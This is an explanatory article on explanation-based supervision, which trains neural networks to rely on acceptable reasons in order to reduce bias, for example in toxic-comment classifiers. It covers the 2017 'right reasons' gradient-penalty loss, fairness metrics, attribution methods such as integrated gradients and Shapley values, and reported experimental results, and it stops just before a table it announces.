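# Explanation-Based Supervision of Neural Networks as a Method for Reducing Bias

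## What explanation-based supervision is and what it is meant to fix

Explanation-based supervision is a method of training neural networks that corrects a network's reasons as well as its answers. In ordinary training, people supply examples with correct answers, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs match them. In explanation-based supervision, the algorithm also computes an explanation of each decision, usually a score for every word or pixel, and adjusts the network to bring that explanation closer to reasons that people have judged acceptable. When used to reduce bias, the method is meant to keep the network from basing decisions on someone's gender, race or religion.

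The standard example comes from content moderation. Jigsaw, a Google unit, trained a network to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, using 127,820 comments that human raters had marked as toxic or not. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Slides from a talk at the Data Council conference list similar cases: "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" scored 0.46. Hate speech classifiers had the same fault. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) describes one that flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa, apparently because it contained the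 word "black".

The training data explain much of this. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of Jigsaw's toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in a test sample from the same source were toxic, so more than half of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58). A program that judged these comments only by the presence of the word would make fewer mistakes by calling them toxic. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) suggests that such an imbalance could come from the make-up of the site's users, the prejudices of the raters, or the way researchers chose which comments to label.

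### Why the right answers leave the reason open

A loss function turns a network's errors into one number, which grows as the network puts more confidence in wrong answers. Training lowers that number through many small changes to the network's parameters, the internal values that determine its output. The loss depends only on the network's outputs and the labels. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that labels therefore specify the correct answer but put few limits on what evidence the network uses to reach it.

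The constraint can be weak. By Jigsaw's figures, a network that flagged every comment containing "gay" and judged all other comments correctly would be wrong on about one comment in 500. The networks could in principle use context, but Dixon and colleagues concluded that, with so few examples, there was "no error signal" to make them do so.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a toy dataset that isolates the problem. Each image was a 5 by 5 grid of coloured pixels. In the first class of images, the four corners always shared a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row always differed from one another; in the second class, neither was true. A network could classify every image correctly by checking either the corners or the top row, but it consistently learned to check the corners, whatever random parameters training started from.

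The choice of rule does no harm here, but it did in another of their experiments, where they added a grey patch to a corner of each image in a collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Without the patches, the same kind of network scored 96% on the test images.

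In a case of bias, the unwanted rule uses a sensitive attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, gender or religion that a decision should not depend on without justification. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) reports that researchers have little faith in deleting the attribute from the data, because a learning algorithm can effectively recreate it from the remaining inputs. An input that carries such information is called a proxy. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a slight statistical correlation with being female in the United States. One such clue reveals almost nothing about a person's gender, but the many clues in a whole browsing history can together predict it fairly well. Deletion also has a drawback for text, where Kennedy and colleagues found that removing identity words reduced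 false alarms but made classifiers worse at detecting hate, since the same words often show whom an insult is aimed at.

### Attributions, rationales and faithfulness

Correcting a network's reasons requires some way of identifying them. Most methods use an attribution, a score for each part of an input that measures how much it contributed to the output. One simple attribution is a gradient, which measures how fast a quantity changes when one of the numbers it depends on changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters to determine which way to adjust them. This attribution instead uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input, to identify which pixels or words would change the prediction if they changed slightly.

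Masking is another way to compute an attribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives "I am a gay man" a toxicity score of 0.80, and that the score falls to 0.15 when a blank replaces "gay". The attribution of "gay" is then 0.65. A gradient could understate this effect. When a network is already close to certain, small changes to the input barely change the output, so the gradient can be near zero even for the word that determined the prediction.

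A rationale is the part of an input, or a written statement, that a person or model gives as the reason for a decision. For example, a moderator might highlight "gross and universally terrible" in a post about some group. The reference rationale is the one that training treats as correct. It can also be negative, where an annotator marks the words or pixels that should be irrelevant.

An explanation can look right and still misdescribe the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. In their hypothetical example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and the accompanying explanation, which is plausible but has little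 to do with how the model reached its prediction, may be worse than no explanation at all.

A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg's second thought experiment is a question-answering system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with the highlights than without them, because they could use them to judge whether to trust an answer. But the highlights would have no connection with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. The usual tests work on the model, for instance by erasing the words that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies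 and so will be wrong about some inputs.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility as the overlap between a model's highlights and those of human annotators. Many explanation-based supervision methods optimise something very close to that overlap, so agreement with the annotators should improve after training whether or not the decision itself has changed.

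### Measuring bias

Researchers use measures based on predictions to find out whether a decision has changed. The counts below are invented and describe a hate speech classifier applied to 200 posts.

| Posts mentioning | Hateful | Hateful and flagged | Harmless | Harmless and flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 20 | 18 | 80 | 24 | 42 of 100 |
| Christians | 10 | 9 | 90 | 9 | 18 of 100 |

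Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. If Ŷ = 1 means that a post is flagged and A is the group it mentions, the condition is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The classifier flags 42% of the posts that mention Muslims and 18% of those that mention Christians, so it misses demographic parity by 24 percentage points.

Equalized odds requires the groups to have the same true positive rate (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags) and the same false positive rate (the share of harmless posts that it flags). In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) must equal P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for both hateful posts (y = 1) and harmless posts (y = 0). The true positive rates match here, at 18/20 and 9/10, or 90% each. The false positive rates are 24/80 and 9/90, or 30% and 10%, so the classifier does not satisfy equalized odds.

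*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds and raised two objections to demographic parity, which the table can illustrate. First, a moderator could achieve parity by flagging another 24 harmless posts about Christians at random, which would help nobody. Second, a perfect classifier would not achieve parity, because it would flag only the posts that really are hateful, which make up 20% of one group and 10% of the other. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds. But equalized odds assumes the labels are correct, so it offers no protection if the people who wrote them were prejudiced.

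Both measures ignore how a decision comes about. Hardt and colleagues chose this deliberately and called such measures "oblivious". To go further, they argued, someone has to interpret individual features or make assumptions about causes, and they preferred to avoid both. Explanation-based supervision takes on exactly that task, since somebody must decide which reasons are acceptable. The rival approach, a fairness penalty, stays with outcomes and adds the gap between groups directly to the loss. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *FAIRER*, give the version for demographic parity as the absolute difference between the network's average outputs for the two groups. (Their phrase "decision rationale alignment" has a separate meaning: parts inside the network should have the same influence on its performance for each group. It involves no reasons supplied by people.)

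Individual unfairness works on one input at a time. It is the change in a prediction when only the group mentioned in the text, or attached to it, changes. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compute it by swapping the group words in a text x for those of every other group and averaging the results:

IU(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x′) over the swapped versions x′ |

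Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicted for the original text. If a post about Muslims gets a toxicity probability of 0.80, and its Christian and Jewish versions get 0.30 and 0.50, the swapped versions average 0.40 and the individual unfairness is also 0.40.

A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on extra copies of its training texts with the group words swapped. Average individual unfairness for race fell from 3.17 to 0.50, but the disparity between racial groups in false negative rates (the share of hateful texts the model missed) rose from 10.04 to 18.45.

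Swapping the group named in a sentence also helps show how far the original problem persists. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current large language models on 421 sentence templates, each filled with seven different groups. Differences in false positives largely disappeared when only the identity word varied. However, two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In 22 of the 30 templates where the worse of these two models missed the version about women, its written reason treated the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, while its reason for another group's version cited protected status. A remedy that only made models less sensitive to identity words would target false positives rather than these misses.

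### The central assumption

Researchers used human reasons to train other classifiers before they used them to train neural networks. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had an annotator highlight the passages that made a film review positive or negative. They then trained a support vector machine, which in their version gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. For every highlighted passage, they made a copy of the review without that passage and required the classifier to be more confident about the original than the copy. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, though for most annotators, marking reasons roughly doubled the time per review. The method was meant to learn more from fewer examples, not to reduce bias.

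Ross and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in general by adding a loss term that penalises large input gradients wherever an annotator has marked the input as irrelevant. The method depends on their premise that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, forcing them to match expert knowledge should also bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. Their tests supported this. When they penalised the corners of the coloured grids, the network switched to the top-row rule, and when they penalised the grey patches, accuracy on the digits returned to normal. They suggested fairness as a future application but did not try it.

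A network can reduce the penalty by ceasing to use an input, or by using it in a way that the chosen explanation doesn't detect. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested how much behaviour changes. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a misleading cue, such as a coloured square or a tint over the whole image. The explanations improved far more than the decisions. Penalties on attributions increased the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy once the cue no longer matched the answer rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything but the clothing masked out, which uses the same human markings but doesn't constrain the explanation, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These pictures were synthetic, and an identity word in a sentence may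 behave differently.

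## How an explanation becomes part of the training loss

An explanation penalty is one extra term in the loss. Dembinsky and colleagues give the general form, which in simplified notation is:

total loss = L(f(x), y) + λ × D(E(f, x), R)

L is the ordinary task loss, which compares the network's output f(x) with the label y. E(f, x) is the attribution for that output, R is the reference rationale, and D measures how far the attribution is from the rationale. The developer chooses the weight λ, which sets how much the explanation counts relative to the answer. At λ = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary task loss. At higher values, training will reduce the network's confidence in its answers somewhat if that improves the explanation enough.

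Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) applied this form to skin photographs in *Interpretations are Useful*. About half of the pictures of harmless lesions contained a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones did, so a network could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. They set the reference for the patches to zero, so any attribution on a patch added to the loss. They also warned that a biased reference will produce a biased model, just as biased labels do.

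Changing λ usually affects a network's explanations much more than its answers. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) reports a test of four networks on medical images across a range of λ values. In one network, the score for the match between explanations and annotated regions rose from 0.140 without guidance to 0.625 at the highest λ, and even low values improved the match strongly. Each network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, varied by only about 0.02 to 0.04 across the guided settings. A developer who tuned λ by looking at the explanations would therefore learn little about its effect on decisions.

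### The 2017 loss, term by term

Most later work builds on the loss that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017. For one training example, it is:

loss = −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼ × ∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ log ŷₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Ross and colleagues labelled the three parts "right answers", "right reasons" and "regular". The "right answers" part is cross-entropy, a standard task loss. Since yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, cross-entropy equals minus the logarithm of the probability ŷ that the network gives to the correct class. Its value is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.30 when it is 10%. The "regular" part, weight decay, discourages large parameters θ. Many networks trained without explanation supervision also use it.

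The "right reasons" part is the explanation penalty, which depends on a mask, A. The mask has one entry for every input of every example, which is 1 if an annotator considers the input irrelevant and 0 otherwise. In a table of loan applications, the gender column could be 1 in every row. In a photograph, the 1s could cover a patch. A 0 means only that the network can use the input without a penalty, not that the input is relevant. An example that nobody has annotated has a mask of zeros and contributes only to the rest of the loss.

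For each marked input, the loss takes the gradient of the network's log-probabilities, summed over the classes, and squares it. Squaring makes positive and negative gradients count equally and penalizes one large gradient more than several small ones. Ross and colleagues chose log-probabilities because these worked best in practice.

Ross and colleagues preferred this penalty to deleting the marked inputs because people make mistakes when they draw masks. The network can still use a marked input if it improves the answers enough to outweigh the penalty. This helps when a mask is wrong, but it also means that a finite λ₁ doesn't guarantee that the network ignores a sensitive attribute.

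### Why it shrinks gradients instead of enlarging them

Ross and colleagues gave two reasons against instead rewarding large gradients on the inputs that should matter. First, a confident network can have gradients near zero even on the inputs that determined its prediction, so rewarding large gradients there would penalize the network for being confident. Second, nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant input should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant input is zero.

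In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) add that people usually find it easier to identify a wrong reason than the right one, and that rewarding the right reason does not necessarily remove the wrong one. A network can use both the object and the misleading patch.

Their benchmark allows a fairly direct comparison of penalties and rewards. Two of the methods used the same kind of attribution, a heat map computed from the network's internal layers, but one penalised attribution on the wrong region and the other rewarded it on the right region. On pictures of clothing with a misleading square in the corner, the penalty raised test accuracy from 58.3% to 78.6%, while the reward left it at 58.2%. On handwritten digits with the same kind of square, the two methods had similar accuracy, at 97.4% and 96.6%, so rewards can work in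 some cases.

### A worked example

A logistic model is small enough to show what the 2017 penalty does. Suppose that a model decides on loan applications, that a is the sensitive attribute (0 or 1), and that b stands for everything else about the applicant. The model computes a score, called the logit, and converts it into a probability of approval:

z = w × a + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weight w determines how much the sensitive attribute a affects the prediction. The two classes are approval, with probability p, and rejection, with probability 1 − p. The gradient of log p with respect to a is w(1 − p), and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −wp. The loss squares their sum, w(1 − 2p). The table compares this sum with two alternatives for w = 1.5.

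| Probability of approval, p | Gradient of p: wp(1 − p) | Gradient in the 2017 loss: w(1 − 2p) | Gradient of the logit: w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.135 | −1.20 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.015 | −1.47 | 1.5 |

At p = 0.9 the penalty is (−1.2)² = 1.44, before multiplication by λ₁. At p = 0.5 the penalty is zero, although the model relies on the attribute just as much. Yet p = 0.5 is the decision boundary, where the attribute is most likely to change the outcome. For an applicant at this boundary with a = 0, changing a to 1 would raise the chance of approval from 50% to 82%.

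In a logistic model the gap does limited harm, because all applicants share the same w and the confident cases will push w down. A deep network can respond to the attribute differently for different applicants, so it could in principle stop using the attribute in clear cases and keep using it in borderline ones. The number of classes also matters. With ten digits, the summed gradient is guaranteed to vanish only when the network gives every digit a probability of 10%, which is rare in a trained network. With two classes it vanishes exactly on the boundary, and decisions about loans, hiring or toxic comments usually have two classes.

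The dependence on p also lets the model reduce the penalty by becoming less confident, without changing w. At p = 0.9, the derivative of the penalty with respect to b is about 0.65, so training lowers b and moves the prediction towards 0.5, even though b has nothing to do with the sensitive attribute.

Penalising the gradient of the logit avoids both problems. The penalty is then w² = 2.25 for every applicant, and the only way to lower it is to shrink w. *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2018) uses logit gradients in a later method, but does so because probabilities very close to zero cause rounding errors.

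Neither version covers a proxy that nobody has marked. If another column always had the same value as a, the model could move the weight of 1.5 from a to that column. The penalty on a would then be zero, but the model would make the same decisions as before.

### A gradient of a gradient

The explanation penalty contains an input gradient, and training uses the gradient of the whole loss, so training requires the gradient of a gradient. In the logit version of the example, the input gradient is w = 1.5 and the penalty is w², so the derivative of the penalty with respect to w is 2w = 3. With λ₁ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, one training step on the penalty alone would reduce w from 1.5 to 1.47.

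In a deep network, the computer works backwards through all the layers to find the input gradient, then differentiates that whole calculation. Rieger and colleagues point out that every component of the network must therefore be twice differentiable and that memory use more than doubles. When they tried the 2017 loss on the skin photographs, they had to limit each batch to 16 images, and higher learning rates made the calculation fail.

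The penalty also made that classifier worse on pictures without patches. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random cancerous image above a random harmless one) fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Rieger and colleagues concluded that penalising gradients had interfered with learning the relevant features. But the memory limits also kept them from trying many settings, so poor tuning may explain part of the drop.

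A gradient describes a network's behaviour only very close to one input. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that this makes it a poor training signal, because a deep network's gradients can change drastically between two inputs that look identical to a person. A network could satisfy the penalty at every training example and still have large gradients at nearby inputs. The three researchers also argue that the 2017 loss relies on heavy weight decay, which smooths the network but weakens its response to relevant inputs.

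Their alternative lets the marked inputs vary within a set range and penalises the largest gradient anywhere in that range. Finding the exact maximum is not feasible for a deep network, so they tested three approximations: trying random variations, searching for variations that make the gradient large, and calculating an upper limit on the gradient. The upper limit usually worked best.

### What the first experiments found

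The best-known test of the 2017 loss is Decoy MNIST, the handwritten digits with grey patches. Ross and colleagues show the accuracy with the penalty only in a chart, but they state that it matches the accuracy without patches, so it was about 96%. Other teams have since repeated the test with their own networks.

| Test on Decoy MNIST | No penalty | 2017 penalty | Trained without patches |
|---|---|---|---|
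| Ross and colleagues | 55% | about 96% | 96% |
| Friedrich and colleagues | 78.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Ghitu and colleagues (average over groups of images) | 63.9% | 92.2% | not reported |

The penalty recovered most or all of the lost accuracy each time. Ghitu and colleagues also found that accuracy on the group of images where each method did worst rose from 22.4% to 85.4% with the 2017 loss and to 94.7% with their upper-limit version. But Decoy MNIST is an easy case because the patches are always in a corner, the mask covers them exactly, and the rest of the image is enough to identify the digit.

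A second test, Iris-Cancer, looks more like a bias problem because the misleading information is in a few known columns of a table. Ross and colleagues joined the measurements of 100 iris flowers to those of 100 breast tumours, so that the flower's species always indicated the tumour's class. The network's test accuracy averaged 92%, but fell to 81% when the flower measurements were missing. After they penalised the network for using the four flower columns, its accuracy was almost identical with and without them. The tumour columns are related to the flower's species only through the tumour's class, whereas real records usually contain other proxies for gender or race.

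For the toy images with two possible rules, Ross and colleagues had to mark the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, before the network switched from the corner rule to the top-row rule. When every small training batch included annotated images, 50 (0.2%) were enough. The switch was gradual, and over a wide range of settings the network used a mixture of both rules. A partly successful correction for bias could likewise leave a network using a mixture of rules.

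Penalising the corners to make the network use the top-row rule reduced accuracy when the training set was small. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, since four corners can match in only 4 ways but three pixels can differ in 24. Penalising everything except the corners let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000. The penalty can therefore reduce or increase the amount of data needed, depending on whether the permitted reason is easier to learn than the forbidden one.

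The usual way to choose a setting such as λ₁, trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, fails here. Held-out data from the same source contain the same misleading cue, so a network can score well by using it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the task loss and the penalty are about equally large. In most of their experiments this meant λ₁ = 1,000. A value ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a far higher one reduced the network's accuracy to that of random guessing.

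Dembinsky and colleagues chose the weight that gave the best accuracy on images where the misleading cue was random. Developers often can't do this, so the small accuracy gains they found for penalties on attributions are, if anything, larger than a developer would get.

### Several models for an expert to choose from

For cases where nobody knows which inputs to mark, Ross and colleagues proposed "find-another-explanation", which creates the masks automatically. It trains a network normally, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, and trains a second network with a penalty for relying on them. The marked inputs are often those whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one. The method then adds the inputs that the second network relies on to the mask for a third, and continues until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert can then inspect the networks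 and pick the one with the best explanations.

On the toy images, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third had nothing left to use and did poorly. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy, although some later networks relied on the patches again. On Iris-Cancer, the later networks were less accurate in training but more accurate in the test, because they depended less on the flowers. An expert would still have had to recognise that the later networks were better, since the first looked best on the training data.

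The method can miss acceptable models. The 2017 paper stated that once the explanations stop changing, "we have spanned the space of possible models". *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), which repeats much of the same text, changes this to "may have spanned" and adds that simple counterexamples exist. In one described by Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez, each example consists of two numbers that always have the same sign, and that sign determines the class. Either number is enough to determine the class, but a network trained normally uses both. The method then marks both as used, which leaves nothing for a second network, and stops.

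Their solution is to train several networks at once and penalize any two whose input gradients point in similar directions. This recovered both single-number rules, as well as all four rules the researchers had built into a harder dataset. It works less well on raw images, where two networks can avoid the penalty by relying on alternate pixels of the same object.

### Penalties that also reward the right reasons

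The 2017 loss is one-sided because it only lowers attribution on inputs that should not matter. Later researchers have returned to two-sided losses, which also raise attribution on relevant inputs. To avoid having to decide how large an attribution should be, they use attributions on a scale from 0 to 1 and set the target for relevant regions to 1.

One example is ALIGN, which Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, developed for image classifiers. For each pixel, its explanation penalty compares the attribution Φ with a mask value M, which is near 1 for relevant pixels and near 0 for the background:

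penalty = −M log Φ − (1 − M) log(1 − Φ)

If a pixel's attribution is 0.2, the penalty is 1.61 when the mask marks the pixel as relevant and 0.22 when it marks it as background. Training therefore raises the attribution of relevant pixels and lowers that of background pixels.

In ALIGN, a second, smaller network (the "masker") produces the masks, instead of a person, and is trained alongside the classifier. The masker's loss rewards masks for which the classifier is confident in the correct answer when given only the selected region, and not confident when given only the rest. Other terms keep the selected region small and smooth. The classifier is trained alone for the first 200 steps so that an untrained masker doesn't guide it, and then training alternates between the two networks.

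This saves annotation, but it changes what the reference means, because the masker selects whatever helps to predict the label. If gender helped to predict who got a job in the past, a masker trained this way would tend to select the signs of gender in a photograph. Someone would still have to decide which of the informative regions in ALIGN's reference are acceptable.

Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS, which combines four collections of everyday photographs, and Terra Incognita, which contains animal photographs from four locations. To isolate the effect of the explanation penalty, they also trained a version without it. On VLCS, the penalty changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.3 percentage points. On Terra Incognita it improved accuracy at three locations, by 2.2 to 6.3 points, and reduced it by 2.4 points at the fourth. (When they replaced the learned masks with the output of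 a general-purpose segmentation program, accuracy on VLCS was slightly lower than with no guidance at all.)

Hong and colleagues also trained on one collection or location and tested on another, which should show whether a network has learned to rely on backgrounds. ALIGN had the highest accuracy in 8 of the 12 VLCS pairings but in only 1 of the 12 Terra Incognita pairings, where it was better than ordinary training in six and worse in six. These results are more mixed than the paper's description of ALIGN as consistently better than the alternatives.

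The evidence is stronger for *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026), which adjusts a large, already trained image classifier using only 1,500 pictures, three for each of 500 classes. A language model lists features that characterise each class, such as "wings" and "long beak" for a bird, and an image model finds them in the pictures. The resulting mask is the reference rationale. One loss term raises attribution inside the mask and another lowers it outside. Each term averages over its own region, so a large background doesn't outweigh a small beak. Elisha and colleagues gave the lowering term a weight of 1.2 and the raising term 0.5, because they considered reliance on misleading backgrounds the main problem.

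They found that the explanation terms alone can make a network collapse. Its explanations look almost exactly like the masks, but its accuracy drops severely because nothing in the loss requires correct answers. To prevent this, they added a term that treats the network's current prediction as the correct label and rewards confidence in it. They then removed each part of the loss in turn. The table gives accuracy in percent for one of their classifiers. ImageNet is the standard test, ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard models get wrong, ImageNet-R contains art and cartoons, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

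| Version | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5 | 16.1 | 33.8 | 35.1 |
| Full loss | 82.6 | 24.1 | 36.3 | 42.3 |
| Without lowering attribution outside the mask | 82.5 | 19.1 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| Without raising attribution inside the mask | 81.3 | 24.1 | 34.4 | 42.1 |
| Without the safeguard | 79.8 | 18.0 | 34.3 | 39.7 |

On ImageNet-A, the version without the raising term did as well as the full loss, which fits Ross and colleagues' original argument that removing wrong reasons matters most. But on ImageNet-R, the raising term accounted for most of the gain, perhaps because art and cartoons often have little background to ignore. Without the safeguard, accuracy on the standard test ended less than two points below where it started, and most of the improvement on ImageNet-A disappeared.

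The improvements also extended to classes that were not among the 500. Averaged over four classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 8.0 points for the unseen classes and 7.3 points for the others. A network that had only learned to produce better-looking explanations for particular classes would not show this pattern. Elisha and colleagues also fine-tuned the same classifiers with the 2017 loss. On a test with rotated objects, that loss raised one classifier's accuracy from 40.3% to 44.8%, while their own method raised it to 52.2%. The two methods use different attributions as well as different losses, so the two-sided design may not explain the gap.

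The safeguard would need care when applied to bias because it relies on the network's current answers being mostly right, with only its reasons needing correction. If a hiring model wrongly rejected a woman, the safeguard would treat the rejection as correct and make the model more confident in it, unless the explanation terms had already changed the decision. When Elisha and colleagues used the true labels instead of the network's own predictions, accuracy on ImageNet-A was 21.4% rather than 24.1%, still well above the original 16.1%. True labels would avoid reinforcing the model's own errors, but in hiring they often record past decisions, which may also have been biased.

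## Which kind of explanation the loss acts on

An explanation penalty can use almost any attribution, and the choice affects how much computation training takes and how the network must change to satisfy the penalty. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) review the main methods and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the inputs in the same order.

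### Gradient × input and integrated gradients

Gradient × input multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

score of input i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The result estimates how much the output would change if the input went to zero. It takes about as much computation as the gradient alone, but it is exact only for a linear model. Like the gradient, it can be close to zero when the network's confidence is very high.

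In the earlier loan example, where the sensitive attribute a was 0 or 1, the multiplication also gives every applicant with a = 0 a score of zero, however large the weight w is. A penalty would therefore act only on applicants with a = 1. Coding the groups as −1 and 1 would avoid this.

Integrated gradients starts from a reference input x′, called the baseline, and averages the gradient along a straight line from there to the actual input:

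score of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. The line usually passes through points where the network is less certain, so the scores don't vanish just because the final prediction is confident. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Both methods are differentiable, but training through them requires the gradient of a gradient, and integrated gradients requires one at each of its steps.

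The choice of baseline can change the attribution scores. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the output is x₁ × x₂ and both inputs are 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets a score of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second input differs from the baseline. A sensitive attribute would therefore get a score of 0 if its value were the same in the baseline as in the input, even if the output depended on it.

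A developer could also use this dependence deliberately, for example by making a sentence about Christians the baseline for the same sentence about Muslims. The other words are identical, so they score zero, and by completeness the group word gets the whole difference between the two predictions. With only two groups, the size of that difference is the individual unfairness defined earlier.

### Turning many coordinates into one score

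A language model represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the standard version of BERT). Gradient methods score each number separately, so researchers have to choose how to combine the scores. A signed average lets positive and negative scores cancel. The L1 norm adds up the scores' absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

In an invented example, a word's embedding is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.4). Gradient × input is then the same as the gradient, with an average of 0, an L1 norm of 1.6 and an L2 norm of 0.81. According to the gradient, replacing the word with one whose embedding is (0, 1, 0, 1) would lower the output by 0.8, although an average of 0 seems to mean that the word has no effect.

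Wang and colleagues found the same problem in hate speech classifiers. They checked whether identity words got larger attributions in predictions with higher individual unfairness. The L2 versions of gradient methods tracked unfairness much better than the signed averages, even though the averages sometimes did better on standard tests of faithfulness. They attribute this to the averages' reliance on getting the direction of each contribution right. The L2 versions avoid this by using only magnitudes, but they don't show whether a word pushed the prediction towards or away from "toxic".

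The training loss penalised the L1 or L2 norm of the scores, so positive and negative scores couldn't cancel to reduce the penalty. The L1 norm pushes equally hard on every nonzero score, which tends to bring small ones to zero, while the L2 norm pushes hardest on the largest scores.

### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion, the masking method from the earlier example "I am a gay man", takes one extra run of the network per word. A word's score is the difference between two outputs, so penalizing that score requires only the ordinary training gradient.

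Occlusion can miss information that appears twice. If "she" and "her" both reveal someone's gender, masking one leaves the other, so both can score close to zero. Wang and colleagues masked all the listed identity words at once during training to simplify the computation, which also avoids this problem for words on the list. Masked text is also unlike the text the network learned from, so part of the change in output may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing word.

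Shapley values come from a 1953 method for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the words of a text one at a time in random order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word arrives, over all possible orders:

score of word i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of words, the sum runs over every set S of the other words, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The exact calculation needs 2ᵈ outputs, about a million for a 20-word text. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, runs the network on a sample of masked texts and fits a weighted regression to the results.

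Whether the method can detect a proxy depends on how it fills in missing inputs. Suppose a model outputs b, a proxy that always equals the gender column a, and both are 1 for half of the applicants and 0 for the rest. Take an applicant for whom both are 1. If the method fills in missing columns from the whole population, gender scores 0 and the proxy scores 0.5. If it uses only applicants who match the known columns, both score 0.25.

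By default, KernelSHAP fills in missing columns with values from the whole population, so penalising its score for gender would not reduce the model's use of this proxy. Researchers disagree about whether to draw those values from the whole population or only from rows that match the known columns. According to Sarpong and Commey, some object that matching confuses correlation with causation, and others that ignoring the known columns tests the model on combinations that never occur.

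### Four explanations of one sentence

Consider a simple classifier for the sentence "Muslims make damn good coffee". With invented weights, it adds up the words as follows and converts the logit to a probability of toxicity:

logit = −3 + 5 (if "damn" is present) + 4 (if "Muslims" is present)

The probability is 99.8% with both words, 88% with only "damn", 73% with only "Muslims" and 5% with neither. The table shows how much of the 99.8% each method attributes to the two words, using their absence as the baseline.

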